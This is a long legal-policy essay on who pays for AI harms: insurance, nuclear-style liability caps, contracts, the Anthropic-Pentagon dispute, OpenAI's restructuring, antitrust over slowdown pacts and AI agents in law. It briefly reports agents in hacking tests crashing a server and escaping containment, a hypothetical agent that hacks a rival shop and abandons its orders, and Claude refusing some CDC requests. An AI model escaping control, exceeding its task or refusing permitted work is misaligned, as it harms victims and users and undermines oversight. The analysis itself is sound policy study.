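The problem could affect leading developers as well as start-ups. Leading developers are worth far more than $5 billion, but much of that value consists of expected profits, which could vanish within days of a disaster. They also have other creditors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements.

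A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company. Lenders with collateral usually collect first, and accident victims share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. In a liquidation, punitive damages rank behind ordinary claims, so an insolvent developer would probably never pay the ones Weil proposes.

Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end a company's dangerous activity. The California utility PG&E filed in 2019 after its equipment started deadly wildfires. It agreed to fund a $13.5 billion trust for the victims, about half of it in PG&E shares, and went on supplying electricity. An AI developer could also reorganise and continue training models, although a state attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that endangered the public.

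If the company closed instead, a trustee would sell its property to pay its creditors, and the most valuable item might be the weights of its best model. The trustee's job is to get a good price, so unless a court or regulator intervened, the buyer could be a less careful company.

### Asset requirements and the people behind the company

A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they release a frontier model. In the example, a minimum slightly above $5 billion would make the safeguard worth buying for the developer, though victims could still collect only about a quarter of a $20 billion loss. The money would have to be kept where neither the developer nor its other creditors could take it, perhaps in a trust. Otherwise it might be gone by the time of the accident. A minimum this high would also exclude universities and start-ups, including some whose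 projects would do more good than harm.

Another option is to collect from the owners. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and a parent company usually doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each and bought only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs. A technology group could likewise put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. The parent would be less protected from liability if it ran that work itself. Under *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a parent company that directly operates a polluting plant can be liable for the pollution.

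In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay a company's unpaid accident claims in proportion to their holdings. If the $2 billion developer caused the $20 billion accident, an investor with a 10% stake would owe $1.8 billion. Large investors would then want to know a lot about containment before investing. But collecting from thousands of small or foreign shareholders would be slow, and companies might seek investors who had little to lose.

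The law could also charge for the risk in advance, through punitive damages after near misses or a fee that rises with the estimated danger. For extinction, no other financial remedy could work. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it has no financial reason to include the risk in its premium.

### Insurers as private regulators

Suppose the law required the $2 billion developer to insure against the full $20 billion loss. An insurer that could check whether the developer had the safeguard would charge about $400 million without it and $200 million with it, before overheads and profit, so the developer would buy the safeguard. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way, and the safeguard would save the developer nothing. Without insurance, it would have saved the developer $20 million. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care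 moral hazard.

Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving the client to pay part of each loss, monitoring its behaviour, making cover conditional on safety practices, or refusing a claim if the client broke the terms (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Some have funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, accepted token compliance, or encouraged clients to hide information.

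To explain this mixed record, Trout argues that insurers can improve safety most where other pressures are weak. A developer whose chatbot gives customers bad advice may lose them, so it already has a commercial reason to fix the fault. But it might lose no customers if its agent wrecked a hospital that was not one of them. Trout therefore recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, from one specialised insurer. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

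Ideally, Trout's specialised insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Dattani wrote with Trout and Rune Kvist, develops the idea. The mutual would enforce safety standards, organise reviews of members' incidents and pool safety research. The essay argues that lawsuits seldom lead to an expert investigation of what went wrong, because most settle.

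In a mutual insurer with five equal members, each developer would bear a fifth of every loss, including those its rivals caused. This would give members reason to inspect one another. But each would bear only a fifth of the cost of its own accidents, unless the mutual charged riskier members more. Members might resist those higher charges, or inspect a rival leniently because that rival would inspect them next.

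### What insurers need, and what they exclude

To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate how often losses will happen and how much they will cost, and it needs many clients who are unlikely to have losses all at once. Home insurers have millions of past claims, and a fire in one house rarely causes another across town. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few past claims, and a flaw in a model exists in every copy of it. Even cyber insurers, who have claims data, are finding it less useful. A speaker quoted by Insurance Times said that cyber insurers reprice over 12-month periods, while AI has cut the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation from months to minutes.

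Many insurers have responded by excluding AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. That figure is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI use in America, and that it regulates by withdrawing cover. Specialist firms are trying to fill the gap, and a post from LawAI lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among them.

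Exclusions probably slow the use of AI more than its development. A hospital may refuse to install a system that its insurer won't cover, but no general rule requires a frontier developer to have insurance before it trains a model. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, October 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Exclusions could also hurt victims. If the Ohio hospital's own policy excluded damage by AI, its insurer would not cover the loss when the developer could not pay.

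Anthropic warned investors about the same gap on 26 October 2026, when it first publicly filed the documents for its planned share offering. It said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*), and that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic kept the warning in its amended filing of 10 November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote it in their suit to stop more powerful AI.

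Companies list risks in IPO filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning of a worst-case AI disaster is poor evidence of how likely one is. The warning is better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic has dealt with insurers and knows what they will cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, points to two disclosures that are more concrete: Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

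### Stories for underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate harms that have no claims history. It borrows from the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers work out the claims for damaged buildings, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

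For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story about a catastrophe. Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, would estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost, and revise their estimates as real incidents occurred. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story and begin another story. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, so that the people who invent a frightening story don't also decide how likely it is.

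In their mathematical model, catastrophes of each type arrive at random, at an average rate λ and with an average loss ξ. The expected annual loss from a type is λ × ξ, and an insurer can add up the types. Suppose underwriters expect a $50 million accident once in 50 years and a $20 billion accident once in 2,000 years:

$50 million ÷ 50 + $20 billion ÷ 2,000 = $11 million a year

If there is also a third type of harm that nobody has imagined, which costs $100 billion once in 1,000 years, the true expected cost is $111 million a year. A premium based on only the first two types, which together account for $11 million of that, would be about a tenth of what it should be.

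More stories reduce this error only if some of them describe the right kind of event. Because the stories are so detailed, underwriters must also judge how many similar events each one represents; the chance of a bomb on one particular corner is almost zero. And no one can check a rate of once in 2,000 years against experience. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove this deep uncertainty, but they claim that, under reasonable assumptions, it improves on estimates that use only past events. A rough estimate might be enough for an insurer that currently excludes AI altogether to offer cover up to a fixed limit.

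### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear power stations but feared unlimited liability. The Price-Anderson Act (1957) capped what they could owe and created a system to pay victims up to the cap. It now has two layers, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes:

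- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, for which the owner pays an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge.

Together these provide about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay victims more. In 2024 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

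Victims of smaller accidents do well under this arrangement. After a severe release of radiation, the plant's owner must give up most of its legal defences. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers had money available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and repaid lost wages. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The total cost was about $71 million, well within the first layer, and no American accident has yet drawn on the second.

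Damages from a larger accident could exceed the fund. The Congressional Research Service compares the fund with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and did over $90 billion in damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving victims to ask Congress for the other $42 billion or more. Payment could also be slow. Each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year, so the second layer would take almost seven years to pay out in full.

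### A cap for AI developers?

The Congressional Research Service considers the liability limits crucial to the start of commercial nuclear power, and the industry still regards them as a precondition for new reactors. The case for a cap to get AI started is much weaker, because investors have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into it without one. A cap might still speed up the riskiest releases, because a developer able to pay for the harm would otherwise delay them.

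That is also why critics call a cap a subsidy. Dari Mattiacci (2003) observes that a legal limit on liability creates the same problem as limited assets. A cap of $16.3 billion would lead a developer that could pay $100 billion to take precautions as though it were much poorer. The cap itself changes nothing for the developer with $2 billion, whose victims gain from the guaranteed fund.

However, the fund may weaken that developer's reason to take care, because other companies pay most of the bill. If a law copied the nuclear figures exactly, the developer would owe about $166 million after a $20 billion accident, and its insurer would owe $500 million. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would save the developer about $1.7 million in liability and perhaps $5 million in premiums. Without the scheme, the same reduction would save it $20 million. Reactor owners have other reasons to take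 care, since they could lose an expensive plant and they need a licence from a regulator that inspects them. An AI developer might lose very little of its own property when an agent escapes.

AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. To cover a $20 billion accident after $500 million of insurance, five developers would each have to promise $3.9 billion, which is more than the $2 billion developer has. They might have to pay just as the accident frightened away their investors.

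A public backstop, in which the government pays for losses above some level, would avoid this difficulty. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002. A government can borrow when an industry can't, so its promise is worth more to victims than a promise from five AI developers. But a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to take care, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. The Department of Energy guarantees its nuclear contractors' liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties if they knowingly and wilfully break the safety rules. These penalties restore some of the incentive to take care, provided that inspectors find the violations.

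## Contract: private agreements that limit or speed up AI development

The Department of Energy promises in its contracts with nuclear contractors to pay for their accidents. AI companies also use contracts to decide in advance who pays for harm, and some contracts restrict what a customer may do with a model or how a developer may release one.

### Private rules, public enforcement

A contract is a set of rules that private parties make for themselves and courts enforce. Under American law, each side must normally give something in exchange for the other's promise. A safety policy that a developer posts on its website usually doesn't meet this requirement, which is one reason the developer can rewrite it.

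A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a cloud company rents computers to the developer in the Ohio case, and the developer promises to test its agents only on machines with no internet connection. If the developer breaks this promise and an agent escapes, the cloud company can sue for breach. The hospital generally can't sue unless the two companies meant to give victims that right. Courts are especially reluctant to find such a right in contracts with the government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had agreed with the federal government to cap the prices they charged certain clinics. The Supreme Court refused to let a county that ran some of the clinics sue over alleged overcharging.

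The cloud company's own remedy would also be limited, because damages for breach normally cover only the other party's loss. If breaking the promise saves the developer $20 million and costs the cloud company $1 million, the developer can pay the damages and be $19 million ahead. The two companies could agree on a larger sum in advance, but a court will not enforce it if it is out of proportion to any likely loss. Judges can order a party to keep its promise, though they usually prefer to award money.

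Contracts also leave gaps, because nobody can foresee everything. A testing agreement from 2024 would probably not mention agents that send one another messages. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that when a contract does not cover a situation, whoever owns the asset decides what happens to it. For a frontier model, that is usually the developer, which owns the weights.

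### Terms of service and indemnities

Anyone who signs up for a chatbot accepts the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 under that clause.

Courts do not enforce every such clause. California law prevents a company from contracting out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a form that waived a hospital patient's right to sue for negligence, because patients need treatment and can't bargain over the terms. A chatbot user could make the same argument, but a judge might think a chatbot less essential than a hospital. Many terms also require private arbitration of disputes. The developer's terms do not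 bind the Ohio hospital, which never accepted them.

Business customers have more room to negotiate. Suppose a software firm builds a scheduling tool on a developer's model, and an error in the model costs a clinic $3 million. If the developer's terms cap its liability at $200,000, the software firm may have to pay the other $2.8 million. The cap gives the firm a strong reason to test its tool but leaves the developer with little reason to fix the model, even if only the developer can fix it.

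An indemnity can shift the cost of liability back to the developer. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers if copyright owners sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment against them. The promise covered only customers who used the product's built-in filters, so it works as a private safety rule. A developer could similarly indemnify a hospital only if a staff member approved every deletion of patient files. The indemnity would be worth little if the developer went bankrupt.

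Some contract terms are meant to slow competitors. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to train competing models, and in January 2025 it said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done so. Such a term has little effect on a company that the developer can't catch or can't collect damages from. Limits on open models are even harder to enforce. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in 2024 researchers with links to China's armed forces described a military tool they had built on a Llama model.

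### Anthropic and the defence department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used the model, so it might never have learned of a breach.

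In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. If Amodei is right about the law, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not protect Americans from the surveillance that worried Anthropic.

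Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and said that other suppliers would not have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it did not, the department would label it a risk to the military supply chain, or might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

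Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

The department designated Anthropic a risk under two separate statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. The courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had retreated from its main argument, that Anthropic had secret access to models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond first. The ruling struck down one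 designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, calling the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. There is some evidence that Claude can be too restrictive, since the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for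 Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But a contract term cannot shut down a model, so the danger Katsas describes is a better argument for checking how Anthropic trains Claude than for punishing the company over the terms it wanted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If both existing rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain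 but can't make contractors cut every tie with Anthropic.

The department's supporters have a reasonable point about who should decide how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier with control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. This concern justifies choosing another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that makes boots should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

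The government's purchasing terms may affect the industry more than either ruling. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. The order set a rule for all the department's AI suppliers without a vote in Congress.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

A developer can also make promises that are hard for its future managers to withdraw, by writing them into its corporate charter or making them to government officials. OpenAI did both in 2025. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and in 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California could have sued to stop the plan.

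They used this power to bargain. Under the deal of October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit kept control of it. The main conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

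- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it.
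- The company must publish a report each year on its progress towards the mission.

The California memorandum binds only OpenAI and the state's attorney general, and it ends only if both agree in writing. A new OpenAI chief executive who wanted to drop the conditions would need the state's consent, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy alone. Disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, but the attorney general kept all the state's other powers, including the power to enforce charity law.

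Members of the public have no such right. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", who therefore depend on one official's willingness to act. Delaware law also lets some shareholders, generally those with at least 2% of the shares, sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. But shareholders have little reason to sue a company for putting profit ahead of its mission.

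The conditions have weaknesses even if the attorneys general are vigilant. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, and its board may give them up. California would probably get its 21 days' notice, but the memorandum gives it no explicit veto. The committee's right to approve safety decisions rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which have nearly the same directors. If the company broke this contract, those directors would have to decide whether to sue a company they also run.

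Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has emerged since. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that nobody has disclosed when or why the committee stepped in.

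The Hugging Face attack was a harder case. According to the coalition, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's hacking tests on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that it has its own staff. By September, OpenAI also had not named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, though it had promised to do so within a year.

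OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. If it treated the testing of an unreleased agent as ordinary research, its directors could consider profit. The attorneys general could dispute this classification, but only if they knew about it.

### Why rivals might want a contract

When Anthropic refused the department's terms, the department could turn to other suppliers. A developer that slows down alone has a similar problem, because its rivals may simply overtake it. A contract between them could solve this in principle. Suppose two developers would each earn $8 billion if both slowed down, and $5 billion if both raced. If only one raced, it would earn $10 billion and the other $2 billion. The last column adds a contract under which a developer that races owes the other $4 billion:

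| What happens | A developer's earnings without a contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| It races and its rival slows down | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| It slows down and its rival races | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Both race | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Without a contract, each developer earns more by racing, whether its rival races or slows down, so both race and earn less than if both had slowed down. A contract makes slowing down the more profitable choice for each of them. But a court will not enforce an agreement that violates competition law, and the companies could face large damages for making one.

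### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate to slow development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day. On 18 September four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development.

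The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They also allege that the coordination began to take shape in July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort.

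Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of a private deal between the companies. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, the American name for competition law. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through agreements among themselves. This warning fits poorly with the injury the plaintiffs claim, which is that their chatbots will improve too slowly.

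A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times the loss, plus legal fees. If a slowdown reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the companies. All four are also defendants in the nonprofits' November suit, which accuses them of developing AI too fast.

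### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, which courts have long read to mean only unreasonable restraints. Companies can break this law without signing anything. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". But rivals do not break the law merely by behaving alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories, and the Court dismissed the case because each company might have had its own reasons to do so.

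The subscribers' best precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to restrict cheap showings of their films. The distributors largely complied, and the Court inferred an agreement among them without proof that they had discussed it with one another. A lawyer could compare Amodei's essay to that letter and the other executives' replies to the distributors' compliance.

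The companies can answer that they were asking for government action. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), rivals may lobby together even for a law that would reduce competition. Altman's reply could help either side. He welcomed a federal framework for safety, but added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. That work could be OpenAI's own precautions or a joint plan, and private messages between the companies would be much better evidence of which. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. If the executives praised a slowdown but all carried on at full speed, subscribers would struggle to prove that their subscriptions were worth less.

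### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and judges could not exempt an industry because they thought competition there was dangerous. An AI developer that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

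Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. It is uncertain which approach they would apply to an agreement to slow research. Even under the rule of reason, competition law has to recognise the benefit. A joint standard for containing agents might qualify if it gave hospitals enough confidence to buy them. A lower risk of human extinction would be harder to count, because it benefits the world rather than the market for AI. Developers could therefore defend a shared test for escapes much more easily than a promise not to train larger models before 2029.

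Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals to delay a technology, because the rivals could choose one that the public needs. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduces air pollution. The companies settled and accepted an order that prohibited such agreements.

European law leaves more room for a safety argument. It prohibits similar agreements but exempts some whose benefits consumers share. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, and counted the environmental benefits in the agreement's favour. AI developers might make a similar case under European law, but winning it would not protect them from lawsuits by American subscribers.

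### Exemptions

In his September essay, Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to prosecute a particular plan, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, so full protection would require a statute. A waiver for conversations might also do little to enable a slowdown. Developers could warn one another about a new way for agents to escape, but they would need a wider exemption to agree on a limit to training.

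The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might give AI companies a legal way to agree on slower development. It lets officials sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors if the US Attorney General first finds that no less anticompetitive plan would achieve the purpose. A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it to slow AI development, an administration would have to conclude that doing so serves national defence, and the Associated Press reports that President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

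Informal encouragement from officials is much less useful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of their scheme to keep prices high by buying surplus petrol. The Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval gave them no immunity. A meeting at the White House would therefore not protect developers that afterwards agreed privately to limit the pace of AI development. They would not need an agreement if Congress imposed the same limit on each of them.

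An exemption would also make it possible to enforce a promise to slow down, as in the table's last column. OpenAI might even need one to keep a promise it has already made. Its charter, which the Delaware conditions require the company to use as its guiding principles, commits it to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI negotiated this with the other developer, subscribers could accuse the two of an illegal agreement.

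Established developers could use an exemption to protect themselves. A cap on training might preserve the lead of the companies that agreed to it, and companies discussing safety could start discussing prices. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring officials to attend the meetings and keep records, and by giving the exemption an expiry date. Developers outside the agreement, including those in other countries, could still develop AI as fast as they liked.

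### People outside the contract

Supporters of governing AI by contract can point out that it produced specific limits while legislators were still debating. The attorneys general secured the power to halt OpenAI's releases without a new statute. Anthropic's terms prohibited a kind of surveillance that, in Amodei's view, existing law does not adequately cover.

But the people whom these limits protect had no part in negotiating them. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million to keep the surveillance clause, but it could lawfully have given the clause up. The Americans whom the department might watch could not have objected, and might not even have known. A contract that makes AI more dangerous can be just as binding. Two companies can agree to release a model by a certain date, and if agents running on that model later attack a hospital, the hospital will have had no say in the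 release date.

Outsiders can sometimes negotiate a contract if they have something to trade. In 2001 a coalition of community groups in Los Angeles agreed to support a large development beside the Staples Center arena in return for promises of jobs, parks and affordable housing, which the coalition could enforce as a contract. People who live near a planned data centre could bargain in the same way if they can delay its permits, but the teacher in Oregon who fears a catastrophe has nothing a developer needs.

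The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI on the teacher's behalf because OpenAI had started as a charity and wanted to restructure. Google and Meta have always been ordinary businesses, so officials cannot use charity law to demand that either company create a committee with the power to halt its models.

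## AI agents in law: who answers for them, and whether they could be parties

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because they knew who ran it. A business that deals with an AI agent may not know who is behind it. Suppose a lamp maker in Michigan gets an email order for 6,000 purple lamps at $30 each from an online shop run by an AI agent. The agent pays a $20,000 deposit, and the factory makes the lamps. The agent then finds a cheaper supplier, cancels the order and closes the shop. The lamp maker is $160,000 short, can't find another buyer for purple lamps, and has only an email address where nobody replies.

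Developers are trying to build agents that could do this kind of business. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Hadfield points out that an agent capable of this might sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and insurance, and hire people.

### Whose act is it?

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human reviews its terms. According to the official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act (2000), also upholds such contracts, but only if the program's act is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. That person is usually the user, but is harder to identify when one company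 trained the model, another built the shopping tool, and a customer supplied the money and a vague instruction.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, offers a possible answer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, does not count computer programs as agents, but a court could borrow its rules. A purchasing manager's order binds the company if the company authorised it or gave the seller good reason to think it had. Suppose the shop's owner had told the AI agent to spend at most $50,000, but had introduced it to the lamp maker as the shop's buyer. The owner would probably have to honour the order, because the lamp maker could not have known about the limit. The lamp maker's case would be weaker if the agent had emailed it without an introduction from the owner. When a human buyer exceeds their authority and the company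 escapes the contract, the seller can usually sue the buyer. The lamp maker would not have that option, because nobody can sue an AI agent.

For torts, the nearest analogy is an employer's liability for its staff, which applies even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The employer is liable only if the employee was doing the employer's work, so a company doesn't normally pay when its delivery driver stops to rob a bank. This limit is hard to apply to AI. An agent that hacks a rival shop has done something its user never asked for, but it may have done so to complete its assigned task.

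Companies have had little success blaming their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant argue that Workday itself, rather than the screening software it supplied, had acted as the employers' agent.

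A court may also need to know what a party was thinking, for example to decide whether it took advantage of a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), automated trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange wanted to cancel them. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer on the winning side had known and intended. This approach works when a person wrote the pricing rule, but nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to order purple lamps and then cancel them.

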